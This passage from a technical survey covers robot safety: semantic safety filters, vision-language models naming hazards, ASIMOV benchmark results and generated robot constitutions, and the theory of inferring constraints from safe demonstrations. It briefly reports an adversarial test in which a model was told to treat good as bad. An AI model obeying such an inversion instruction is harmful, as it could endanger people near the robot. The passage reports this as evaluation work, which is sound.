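where x, y and z give the position of the robot's hand relative to the centre of the region, and the a's are the region's half-widths. Other exponents give boxier shapes. In one demonstration, the filter let h fall by at most h² per second normally and h²/4 near an object that called for caution. If the region extends 20 cm to each side and the hand is 30 cm from the centre at the same height, h is 1.5² − 1 = 1.25. It may then fall by 1.56 per second normally, but only by 0.39 with caution, so the hand has to approach four times more slowly.

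Brunke and colleagues made the rule against tilting the cup a penalty rather than a strict constraint, because a strict one could leave the filter with no permitted command.

Newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to propose hazards from camera images. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), the model marks safe and unsafe regions with short expressions such as ON(floor) or NEAR(desk), and a perception system locates these regions around the robot. An expression like NEAR(lift shaft) could protect the warehouse robot. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026) add an earlier step, in which the model decides whether to reject the task because it could cause irreversible harm. If not, the model lists pairs of objects that the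 robot must keep apart, and the program builds a map of risk around them.

### Whether the model names the hazard

Brunke and colleagues compared GPT-4o's proposals with a reference set of more than 50 constraints. When they requested all the constraints for a scene at once, the model found 78% of the reference set, and only 29% of its proposals were correct. Asking about one combination at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%. They had adjusted the prompt until the results were accurate enough on their validation data, so accuracy may be lower on new scenes.

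Sermanet and colleagues built a much larger test, the ASIMOV benchmark. Some of its questions come from injury reports that US hospital emergency departments submit to a national database. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro turned the reports into situations, each with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. Other questions use photographs of ordinary homes and offices to which an image generator added a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot. The score is the share of answers that match human judgements of whether an action is undesirable. Without any special instructions, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.6% on the injury questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 89.7%.

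They also used Gemini to write *robot constitutions*, lists of safety rules in plain language that go into a model's instructions. The program generates rules from the edited photographs, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being, and merges them. It can then invent a case in which following a rule would be wrong and amend the rule to account for it. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended version tells the robot to minimise harm.

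The table shows Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores on the whole benchmark. In the adversarial test, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and vice versa, but still obey its constitution.

| Rules | Normal | Adversarial |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated rules | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

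The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal use, the best generated constitution added only about four points, and some of that gain may have come from changing the question from whether an action is undesirable to whether it breaks the rules. Detailed rules helped far more when the model's own judgement was compromised. But the amended constitution is about 300,000 characters long, which makes it hard for people to check.

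*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) released ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the ASIMOV benchmark. One written scenario describes a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the model has to pick the most likely injury from four options. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% on such questions. Accuracy was lower on videos, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But a robot would have to notice the danger unprompted, which is harder than picking poisoning from four options.

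### Whether the machine then avoids it

In Brunke and colleagues' tests, people steered a real robot arm holding a cup of water around a laptop and books. The arm violated a constraint 59.4% of the time without a filter and 41.9% of the time with a filter that only prevented collisions. It never violated a constraint with the semantic filter, in these tests or in those with other objects. The semantic filter also worked with learned controllers in a kitchen, where it kept a metal cup out of a microwave and a pressurised spray can off the stove.

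The researchers counted violations only of the constraints that the language model had generated. A violation rate of zero therefore shows that the robot obeyed those constraints, but it could still have encountered hazards that they didn't cover. The comparison with the reference constraints is better evidence of whether the generated constraints were complete.

The robot might follow safety constraints less reliably if the model chose the actions itself. In one ASIMOV-2.0 test, the model is given a robot's limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kg, and has to point to the objects in an image that the robot can handle safely. Depending on the model, 38.6% to 75% of responses broke the limits. The models had received the limits in writing, so these errors came from applying them to the image.

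Training can reduce such errors. Jindal and colleagues prepared 200 examples in which the model lists every object and marks each as allowed or not before answering. After training on these examples and a further stage that penalised violations, a Gemini robotics model broke the limits less often than any other model tested. The training examples came from the same process as the test, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

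Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, found that written safety rules can have little effect on the output of vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. They suggest that the models may not follow safety instructions unlike any in their training data.

*Inspect Robots* (2026) gave four dangerous instructions to six recent language models controlling robot arms. One instruction was to mutilate a human-shaped object, and four of the six models refused it in most trials. These refusal tests cover dangerous requests, but a robot can also meet a hazard during a harmless task, such as carrying a parcel past the lift shaft. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) argues, partly for this reason, that accept-or-refuse tests are insufficient. It also tests a robot's choice between recovering by itself and handing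 over to a person.

A separate filter can enforce a constraint even if the controller ignores it, but the filter must still detect when the robot is close to violating that constraint. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on 500 images of a robot arm, half of them showing failures. They named the objects to avoid in each prompt and asked whether the robot had disturbed them. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B recognised 85.6% of the failures but also classified most of the safe images as failures, and two other models recognised no failures. Brunke and colleagues' filter avoids this problem by checking measured positions and using the language model only to decide which regions to forbid.

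Google's newer robotics models both recognise hazards and control other systems. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to a robot and asks for human help when it is uncertain. But the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the detection of people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

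### Adding a constraint without retraining

Many learned filters, including Seo and colleagues' UNISafe, are trained for one failure set. If warehouse staff discovered a new hazard, they would have to retrain the filter. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the constraint as an input. The user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid, and the filter adapts to it while the robot is running.

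The filter works with a world model's latent states, z for the current camera image and z_c for the constraint image. A small network called the failure projector then converts both into a form, written z̃ and z̃_c, in which similar failures are close together. The failure margin is

$$\ell(z;z_c)=-\operatorname{sim}(\tilde z,\tilde z_c),$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. A state counts as a failure if ℓ is at or below a threshold δ. With δ = −0.8, for example, a similarity of 0.8 or more is a failure.

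The robot has to act before it reaches such a state, so a second network estimates

$$V(z;z_c)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t}\ \ell(z_t;z_c).$$

V(z) is the smallest margin the robot would reach from z if it did its best to avoid the failure. Training uses a version that gives later steps less weight. The filter predicts the state that the proposed action leads to and allows the action if V at that state is above δ. Otherwise, a backup policy takes over.

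The program prepares the filter for constraints that nobody has chosen yet by drawing images at random from the world model's training data and treating each one as forbidden. The robot practises avoiding them inside the world model. The researchers then set δ using pairs of images that show the same failure by the user's standards, so that the filter recognises a chosen share of them, such as 90%.

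One experiment compared AnySafe with a filter built for one fixed failure set, a circle in the middle of a simulated car's map. The fixed filter distinguished safe from unsafe states with 96.5% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, and its backup policy kept the car safe in 90.8% of runs. AnySafe, tested with 50 different constraint images, achieved 94.2% accuracy and kept the car safe in 92.4% of runs. Without the failure projector, these figures dropped to 75.5% and 83.6%. In this test, AnySafe could therefore adapt to different constraints with little loss of performance, provided that it had a suitable measure of similarity.

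The researchers compared AnySafe with three fixed filters, each trained for a different forbidden region, on a real robot arm sweeping small objects across a table. AnySafe's estimates of danger for those regions were similar to those of the fixed filters. When the researchers gave AnySafe an image of a place between two of the regions, it identified the new danger, which none of the fixed filters did.

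AnySafe doesn't recognise hazards by itself, so a person or another model has to choose the image. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the image was in the world model's training data. The failure projector learned similarity from the positions of the car and of the objects on the table, so it can represent a new place where objects must not go. These tests do not show that it could represent a new kind of hazard, such as water above electronics.

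Tabbara and colleagues' filter takes the constraint in words, such as "avoid the wine bottle", and uses a pretrained model to encode the words together with the camera images. In one simulated task, an arm had to move a block without touching the named objects. Without a filter, the arm hit one of them in 76% of runs. Separate filters for each object reduced this to 56%, and a single general filter reduced it to 46%. But the arm also delivered the block less often, in 54% of runs with the separate filters and 40% with the general one, compared with 100% without a filter.

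They then steered the arm towards a forbidden object and, in a separate run, towards a harmless one. With objects from the filter's training, the arm touched the forbidden one in 26% of runs and the harmless one in 74%. With new objects, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter hardly distinguished between them. It handled new objects better on a task where it had to guide the arm to blocks in a given order. With three blocks, two of them in new colours, the arm picked up the right ones in 82% of runs.

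### Hazards that nobody has recorded

A pretrained model may not recognise a danger that people have never described, such as an unexpected reaction between two new materials. The ASIMOV benchmarks cannot measure this weakness, because their questions come from recorded injuries, known safety limits, or situations invented by people or generated by models.

Most hazards that are new to a particular robot are already known to someone, and a rule learned from one source can apply to another. Sermanet and colleagues generated their robot constitutions only from edited photographs, yet a list of six such rules raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the hospital injury questions from 89.7% to 94.7%.

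Human records also contain more information about human bodies than about robots. Jindal and colleagues found that the best models made the most errors on limits involving the shape and type of the robot's gripper, and suggest that the models were trained on too little information about such hardware.

Some hazards are well known in general but invisible in a particular case. If the slippery aisle looks like any other floor, a model cannot recognise the danger from general knowledge, but it could infer it from the drivers' detour. For the lift shaft, general knowledge reveals a danger that the demonstrations do not, so a robot could benefit from using both sources.

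Brunke and colleagues' system picks labels from a fixed list, so it may also fail to pass a documented hazard to the language model if the list has no label for it. The terrain classifier that had no category for lava had the same limitation.

### When false alarms pile up

A model that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 wrongly reported a failure in 4.8% of safe images. If one image in 1,000 showed a real failure and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 86 would be correct. A robot that checked one image per second would raise more than 170 false alarms an hour.

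Needless constraints can accumulate in the same way. Brunke and colleagues considered 12 spatial relations, and one of their scenes contained 17 objects, giving 204 combinations for each object the robot might carry. If the model wrongly labelled 5% of them unsafe, the robot would have about ten extra restrictions. A majority vote helps with random errors but not with mistakes the model makes consistently. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule in its constitution that protected fragile items.

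An unnecessary restriction may not hinder a robot much if the robot can easily go around it. When people steered Brunke and colleagues' arm to move a bottle, they completed 132 deliveries an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the time spent violating constraints fell from 5% to zero. But in Tabbara and colleagues' table-wiping task, the arm removed 62% of the dirt without a filter and only about 6% with one. That filter had to avoid just one or two named objects, so a long list of hazards did not cause the drop. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues include harmless versions of dangerous tasks in their evaluation, which would expose a system that achieves safety by refusing too much.

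## What safe demonstrations can and cannot reveal

Given the same recordings of the warehouse drivers, a program that looks for the fewest constraints may let the robot roll towards the open lift shaft, because nothing in the recordings gives a reason to forbid it. A program that stays within demonstrated behaviour would keep the robot away, because no driver went there. The recordings provide no evidence about the shaft, so the decisions differ only because the programs make different assumptions about places the recordings don't cover.

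### How far into a hazard the evidence reaches

Even for a hazard that experts visibly avoid, safe behaviour reveals less than one might expect. Chou and colleagues proved this in 2018. Let 𝒜 be the unsafe set and Δx the greatest distance the vehicle can move in one time step. If the learner assumes nothing about the shape of 𝒜, the states it can prove unsafe all lie in an outer shell, one step thick:

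$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{provable}}\subseteq\{x\in\mathcal{A}:\ \text{distance from } x \text{ to the edge of } \mathcal{A}\ \le\ \Delta x\}.$$

A learner can show that a particular state is unsafe only if that state lies within Δx of a safe one, where Δx is the farthest the vehicle can move from one state to the next. A run that does better on the task objective than the expert's must contain at least one unsafe state. To show which state is unsafe, the learner has to know that all the others in the run are safe. These include the states just before and after it, which are at most Δx away.

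Suppose a slippery patch is 4 metres square and the robot moves at most half a metre per step. The recordings can prove that the patch is slippery only within half a metre of its edge, a shell that covers 7 of the 16 square metres. With steps of at most 10 centimetres, the shell shrinks to about 1.6 square metres. In continuous time there are no steps, so the recordings can prove only that the edge itself is slippery.

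A robot can avoid the patch without knowing about its interior, since a robot with steps no longer than Δx must land in the shell before going deeper. But the whole shell can rarely be identified from the recordings. When drivers minimise distance, straight stretches of a recording provide no information about hazards, so it may not be possible to prove that the long straight sides of a forbidden area are unsafe. There is also nothing to learn when the vehicle's dynamics allow only one way to get from one recorded point to another, because there is no alternative run.

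Chou and colleagues could mark interior states as unsafe by dividing continuous runs into grid cells, but this weakens the guarantee. The marked area may extend beyond the true hazard by as much as the vehicle can travel during the longest stretch that the algorithm altered, which lasted 19.1 seconds in their driving experiment. They found this bound very conservative in practice, and further demonstrations can correct the excess.

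The boundary that a learner finds may enclose all the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failure states themselves. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that methods for learning constraints from demonstrations recover this set.

### Which costs fit the drivers' behaviour

A more general way to measure what behaviour reveals is to describe every cost function that would explain it. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the *advantage* A(s, a), which is the reward from taking action a once and then following the expert, minus the reward from following the expert throughout. For a hard constraint, their conditions amount to

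$$c(s,a)\;\begin{cases}=0 & \text{if the expert sometimes takes } a \text{ in } s,\\ >0 & \text{if the expert never takes } a \text{ and } A(s,a)>0,\\ =0 & \text{if the expert never takes } a \text{ and } A(s,a)\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The second line is the argument about untaken shortcuts. The third line reflects a choice by Yue and colleagues to keep only the cost functions that forbid as little as possible. Without that preference, an action that nobody had a reason to take could have any cost, and the expert's behaviour would still be optimal.

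In the warehouse, we can treat each route as a single action. Crossing the slippery aisle would earn −10 instead of −14, an advantage of 4, so its cost must be positive to explain why the drivers avoid it. Rolling across the lift shaft and back on the way to the packing table might add 30 seconds if the floor there were solid. Its advantage would be −30, so we don't need a cost to explain why the drivers avoid it. We can therefore infer the aisle's hazard from the recordings, but not the shaft's, because no task gives the drivers a reason to go there.

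How tempting an unsafe route is does not depend on how severe the harm would be. The skid, which might only dent a parcel, can be inferred from the recordings, but the fall down the shaft, which would destroy the robot, cannot. Even for the aisle, the conditions require only that the cost be above zero, so a cost of 0.01 explains the detour as well as a cost of 1,000. Under a hard constraint, the recordings therefore don't show how bad the harm would be.

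More data on the same tasks would not identify the true cost function. Yue and colleagues also designed two efficient ways to explore an environment, which reduce errors in the estimated dynamics and expert policy. Even with perfect estimates, however, the learner would know only which cost functions fit. The same limit applies to Zhang and colleagues' 2026 method, which looks for violations among simulated runs that earn more reward than the expert's.

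### Two rules that no recording can separate

The argument extends to whole kinds of hazard. Let μ be the friction of the floor and d the depth of any drop under the robot's wheels. Compare two rules:

- Rule 1 forbids states with μ below 0.3.
- Rule 2 forbids states with μ below 0.3 or d above 2 centimetres.

The drivers always stayed on level floor, and every faster route they passed up was also level. The two rules therefore agree on every recorded state and on all of those faster routes, and differ only at the shaft.

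No algorithm can tell from the recordings alone whether a location the drivers never entered is hazardous. Two buildings might be identical except that the first has an open shaft at such a location and the second has solid floor. If the drivers and their tasks are the same, the recordings will be too, and a learner that sees nothing else must produce the same rule for both buildings. That rule will be wrong in the first building if it allows the location and wrong in the second if it forbids it. A learner that chooses at random will be wrong at least half the time in one of the buildings.

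Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to infer a person's hidden reward, which in their model includes safety concerns. They prove that if some combination of features has the same total under every available policy, no choice of task rewards in that environment can reveal how much the person cares about it. When the total varies only slightly, their guarantee is correspondingly weak. Demonstrations can reveal a constraint only if the variation appears when we compare what the experts did with what they could have gained by acting differently.

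### Features as a hidden list of hazards

A program that receives only friction and speed cannot express Rule 2. Someone has to decide that the robot should measure drops, and that person has probably thought about falling. Choosing the features therefore requires some of the knowledge about hazards that these methods are supposed to make unnecessary. A feature list can be less specific than a hazard list, since friction alone covers water, oil and ice, including spills that nobody anticipated. But the learner cannot detect a hazard that changes none of the features.

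If designers instead supply everything the sensors record, the learner can express more rules, but more rules also fit the demonstrations. Suppose drivers detour around a slippery aisle that differs from all their routes in five ways: low friction, dim lighting, green paint, a low ceiling and no shelves. A rule could forbid any place with at least one property from a chosen subset of these five. There are 31 non-empty subsets, and each gives a rule that explains the detour. One bans every dimly lit aisle, and another bans only green paint, so it allows a slippery aisle painted grey. A short feature list would settle which rule is right by assumption, but with the full sensor record, the demonstrations cannot identify the right rule until the drivers have faced enough different combinations of properties.

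In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) found a similar trade-off in the reverse problem, where the constraints are known and the reward is not. In their simplest example, an expert chooses between two actions and takes the second 75% of the time, the most the constraint allows. Without the constraint, this behaviour would show that the second action's reward is higher by about 1.1 on their scale. With it, any larger difference fits just as well, because the expert cannot take the second action more often.

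An observer can recover the true reward if it is built from sufficiently restricted features. Checking whether the features qualify requires comparing them with the safety costs, so this guarantee also requires a list of constraints. Ambiguity about the reward matters for learning constraints as well, because the observer cannot be sure which other routes would have earned the expert more reward.

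### What 300 clean runs establish

Safe runs can also support a statistical claim that doesn't depend on the expert's motives or on any choice of features. Suppose each run has the same probability p of breaking the constraint, independently of the others. The probability of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099 .$$

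300 clean runs are compatible with a violation rate of about 1% per run, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet making 10,000 deliveries a day would break the constraint about 100 times a day. For large n, the bound after n clean runs is about 3/n, so it takes about 30,000 clean runs to bring it down to one in 10,000.

The bound covers only runs drawn from the same distribution as the 300 runs. If one delivery in 10,000 goes past the lift shaft, and every such delivery ends in a fall, 300 random deliveries have a 97% chance of including none of them. The overall violation rate is 0.01%, well below the bound, but a robot assigned to that job will certainly fall. If the warehouse later moves its packing table next to the shaft, the 300 runs give no bound for the new mix of jobs.

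Clean runs by human drivers put an upper bound on the drivers' violation rate, but not on that of a robot trained on their recordings. The robot may leave the safe region even if every training example was inside it. Also, 300 runs by one driver on one route are not equivalent to 300 independent runs, because a condition that makes one of them safe probably makes the others safe too.

### Learning from safe examples alone

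Computer scientists have studied learning from positive examples since the 1980s. The learner sees only members of a category, such as safe states, and must decide what else belongs to it. Leslie Valiant, who founded the theory, remarked that it may be reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but less reasonable to do so for non-elephants. The same problem applies to hazards, which have little in common except that they cause harm.

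A learner that draws the safe region too large may never detect the error, because every further safe example also fits the larger region. The cautious solution is the *closure*, the set of points that belong to every candidate region containing the examples. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) restates a 1989 result that this works only if the overlaps of finitely many candidate regions form a class with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is.

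*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) notes that boxes with sides parallel to the axes are closed under intersection, so the closure of a set of examples is the smallest box around them. If safe combinations of speed and load form a box, the smallest box around the safe examples never accepts an unsafe combination, and a textbook calculation shows that 351 random safe examples are enough to be 95% sure that it rejects at most 5% of safe cases.

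Safe demonstrations alone are not generally enough to learn a straight-line limit. Imagine 1,000 possible states arranged in a circle, with a line that may cut off one of them as unsafe. After 50 safe examples, any of the other 950 or more states could be the unsafe one, and that state might account for half of the situations the robot will meet. A learner that accepts all unseen states could then be wrong half the time. If it rejects them and there is no hazard, it wrongly rejects at least 95% of the states. More examples don't solve the problem in general, because the circle could have any number of states. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) describes the overall picture as largely negative, since almost no interesting classes can be learned from positive (here, safe) examples alone.

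More classes become learnable if the learner also receives unlabelled examples, such as random positions from a survey of the building. Every class with finite VC dimension is then learnable, provided that no situation is more than 1/σ times as likely in real use as in the survey. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many examples, and a survey that underrepresents some situations tenfold may require a hundred times as many. According to work cited in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026), for some classes no number of positive examples can replace the unlabelled ones.

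Unlabelled examples help because a place that appears in the survey but never among the safe examples is probably unsafe. That inference requires the safe examples to be a random sample of the safe situations the robot will face. Warehouse recordings are not a random sample, because drivers go where their deliveries take them. Drivers never enter the lift shaft, but they also never visit a safe corner where nobody stores anything. A place's absence from the recordings is evidence of danger only if people would otherwise have gone there, which is the requirement of temptation again.

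### Preferring simple explanations

When many constraints fit the demonstrations, a learner can choose the simplest. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes this as the aim of inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Preferring simpler constraints can fill in the parts of a hazard that the shell theorem does not determine, as it did with Chou and colleagues' boxes.

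The simplest constraint that fits the demonstrations can also be wrong. In a 2019 experiment by Chou and colleagues, the true unsafe region was a U made of three boxes, and the program used as few boxes as the data allowed. Two boxes were enough to explain the first two demonstrations, but they also covered safe ground. The third demonstration forced the program to add a third box, which removed the error. The researchers had chosen these demonstrations to be informative, and the program needed more when they were random.

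They also prove that every box found in this way touches the true unsafe region, even when there are too few boxes, so the program does not add a separate hazard where none exists. But the simplest explanation of the warehouse recordings treats the lift shaft as ordinary floor. When the recordings leave open whether an unseen kind of hazard is safe, preferring the simplest explanation means classing it as safe.

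Lindner and colleagues' convex safe set, the largest that safe demonstrations alone can justify, reflects the opposite preference. It keeps the robot out of the shaft, and also out of the sound but empty corner. The recordings cannot show which preference is right, so the choice has to depend on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

### Giving experts more varied tasks

New tasks can make it tempting to cross a hazard that earlier tasks gave no reason to cross. If the warehouse opened a second packing table beyond the lift shaft, a driver might take 20 seconds to go around the opening when the straight line would take 12. The demonstrations would then contain the same kind of evidence about the shaft as about the aisle. Varied tasks also rule out false constraints, as Kim and colleagues' ten-goal maze showed.

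Choosing tasks at random helps more when tasks often tempt people towards the hazard. If one task in 1,000 does, about 3,000 random tasks are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one such task. In Chou and colleagues' small grid, however, no possible task could tell the last two uncertain cells apart.

Amin and colleagues calculate how quickly a learner can improve when tasks keep changing. For each task, the agent proposes a policy, and the person demonstrates a better one if the proposal is clearly worse than what they would have done. If the hidden reward depends on d features and ε is the loss the person tolerates, the number of corrections is at most

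$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

With ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to about 1,065 corrections, regardless of the number or order of tasks. In the worst case, the number of corrections must grow at least in proportion to the number of features, d. The agent may never learn the full reward, but it only needs to know the parts that affect its tasks.

This is encouraging if a person checks each proposal before the robot acts on it and recognises the danger. Otherwise, each correction comes after a mistake, and the robot could fall down the lift shaft before learning to avoid it.

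### Choosing which demonstrations to request

An agent that can design its own tasks learns much faster. In Amin and colleagues' construction, the person chooses in every state between staying there and moving to a reference state. The agent varies an extra reward for staying, observes the choices, and halves the range of possible hidden rewards each time. If the hidden rewards lie between −1 and 1, four demonstrations are enough to estimate every state's reward to within 0.1. But each demonstration has to reveal what the person would do in every state. In a warehouse, that would mean asking drivers how much money would persuade them to stay at each spot, including dangerous ones such as a lift shaft.

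Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, developed a more practical method for physical constraints. It starts from a few demonstrations and repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process, a model that gives both an estimate of the constraint and its uncertainty at every point, to the places where a demonstration touched the constraint's boundary.
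2. Draw several plausible constraints from this model.
3. On the boundary of each, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
4. Request a demonstration whose start and goal are placed so that the shortest route will probably press against the true boundary near that point.

The last step is to choose starts and goals that tempt the demonstrator to violate the constraint. With a simulated vehicle and three differently shaped obstacles, the learned constraint misclassified between 0% and 0.44% of test positions, compared with 0.88% to 5.08% when the starts and goals were random. With a simulated quadcopter, the error fell from 5.77% to 0.81%. The demonstrations came from an optimiser that knew the constraint and minimised a known cost function.

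The method assumes that the designers have already chosen the space in which the constraint lies, usually position. It therefore greatly reduces uncertainty about where a boundary runs, but not about which properties matter. Position is still useful, because requests that covered the whole warehouse could reveal the lift shaft as a place to avoid, even if nobody had named it as a hazard. The resulting constraint would describe the shaft's location but not the danger of falling.

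A robot could also ask whether a particular state is safe. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) shows that adding such questions to positive examples makes more classes learnable, though still fewer than are learnable from labelled positive and negative examples.

Requesting demonstrations also carries a physical risk. In most of Qiu and colleagues' simulations, a proposed start or goal needed only an estimated 55% chance of being safe, and for some starting points 30% was enough. A driver who knows about the shaft can refuse to start there or go around it, but one who doesn't could fall in while carrying out the request.

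## Whether a learned constraint still holds in a new task, machine or place

A warehouse operator might infer from drivers' detours which parts of the floor to avoid, then want to use that knowledge for new deliveries, heavier robots and perhaps a second building. Researchers disagree about how much of it carries over. Some learn the constraint as a penalty inside the reward, but others object that such a penalty stops working once the task changes. Researchers also disagree about whether demonstrations reveal the hazard itself or the larger set of states from which a particular machine can no longer avoid it.

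### Learning the constraint as part of the reward

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) usually solves three nested problems. In Kim and colleagues' game, the algorithm looks for a constraint c, a multiplier λ that sets the constraint's weight, and a policy π.

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) showed that the multiplier is often unnecessary. In the game, the multiplier λ and the constraint c appear only as a product, the penalty λc subtracted from the reward. If multiplying any candidate constraint by a positive number gives another candidate, the program can learn λc directly. The problem is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known task reward and a learned penalty.

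They compared this approach with the neural-network ICRL method that Malik, Anwar and colleagues introduced in 2021, using the five simulated robots from Liu, Luo and colleagues' benchmark. Even a basic version broke the constraints less often than ICRL. An improved version kept the penalty close to zero on the expert's states, estimated future reward and future penalty separately, and periodically reset part of the network. It also collected significantly more reward before the first violation. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the running robot's demonstrations contained violations, both the improved version and ICRL still had violation rates near zero.

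Results varied a lot between training runs, and on two of the five robots the difference between the methods could be due to chance. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms to train their policies. Hugessen and colleagues therefore conclude only that the simpler approach is competitive.

### How a new reward cancels the penalty

In the first section, a robot with a fixed penalty for crossing the slippery aisle started crossing it when pallets lengthened the detour. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the general form of this problem in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they call the learned penalty a reward correction.

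In their example, an agent on a small grid can reach its goal in three moves through a forbidden cell or in five moves around it. The goal is worth 10, and every move after the first multiplies its value by 0.7. The direct route is therefore worth 10 × 0.7² = 4.9 and the detour 10 × 0.7⁴ = 2.4. The expert takes the detour. A penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell explains this, because it lowers the value of the direct route to 1.9.

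Now suppose the goal is worth 20. The direct route is worth 9.8 − 3 = 6.8 and the detour only 4.8, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. (In the paper, the agent's moves also become less reliable in some cells, which lowers the detour's value to 4.0.) A penalty of 300 would have kept the agent out. But any penalty above 2.5 explains the expert's behaviour equally well, so the demonstrations don't show how large the penalty must be when the rewards change.

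A hard constraint doesn't have this problem, since no reward can outweigh it. Let A(s, a) be the advantage of an action, meaning how much more reward it would earn than the expert's choice. Yue and colleagues prove that the learned hard constraint keeps the agent away from every state-action pair in

$$G=\{(s,a):A_{\text{old}}(s,a)>0\}\ \cap\ \{(s,a):A_{\text{new}}(s,a)>0\}.$$

The theorem covers unsafe actions that would tempt an expert in both the old setting and the new one. It gives no protection against a shortcut that becomes attractive only in the new setting. For example, a constraint learned in one building may allow a quick route past an open lift shaft in another.

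The penalty has an advantage in training. Yue and colleagues derive upper bounds on the number of samples that each approach needs if it samples all states and actions evenly:

$$n_{\text{penalty}}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{4\gamma^2R^2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad n_{\text{constraint}}\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

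|𝒮| and |𝒜| are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest possible reward and ε is the permitted error. The number σ grows when some actions are only slightly better or worse than the expert's, because the learner must work out which ones beat it. Apart from the constants, the bound for the constraint is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². That is about 11 for the discount factor of 0.7 in the grid example and 10,000 for 0.99. Since both formulas are upper bounds, the true gap could be smaller.

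The researchers tested both approaches on four 7 by 7 grids. For the new settings, they raised the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. Training with the penalty produced a good policy faster in the original grids but led to violations in all the new ones. With the learned constraints, the policies' costs fell towards zero and their rewards approached the expert's. The pattern was similar for a simulated running robot when the researchers increased its rewards by 10% and added noise to its observations, though they trained each method only three times.

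Learned costs are less reliable if the constraint is soft. Without discounting, suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.8, the true cost of a forbidden cell is 1 and the learned cost is 0.85. Both costs exceed the limit, so either one rules out the direct route. If the agent moves to a setting where its step into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time, the true expected cost falls to 0.9, which is still too high. The expected cost under the learned value falls to 0.765, so the agent takes the route. The learned cost was more reliable when only the reward changed. In one grid with a soft constraint, the penalty became unsafe once the goal's reward rose by 60%, while the learned cost remained safe even when the reward doubled.

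A constraint could be safe in a new setting and still forbid far too much. Yue and colleagues also bound the loss from such excess caution, assuming that the true constraint is the same in both settings:

$$\text{loss}\ \le\ \frac{2}{\eta}\,\max\Big\{\tfrac12\,d^2\sin^2\theta,\ \frac{2\varepsilon_1}{\sigma_R}\Big\}.$$

Here d is the error in the learned cost, θ measures how different the two sets of dynamics are, and ε₁ is the loss with the new reward under the old dynamics. The constants η and σ_R depend on the problem. The theorem requires every policy to visit every allowed state with some minimum probability, a condition few real machines would meet. For long tasks, σ_R is also extremely small because it contains a factor that can be as small as e⁻²⁰⁰ when γ is 0.99, so the bound is of little use unless ε₁ is practically zero.

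### Why one penalty cannot serve every task

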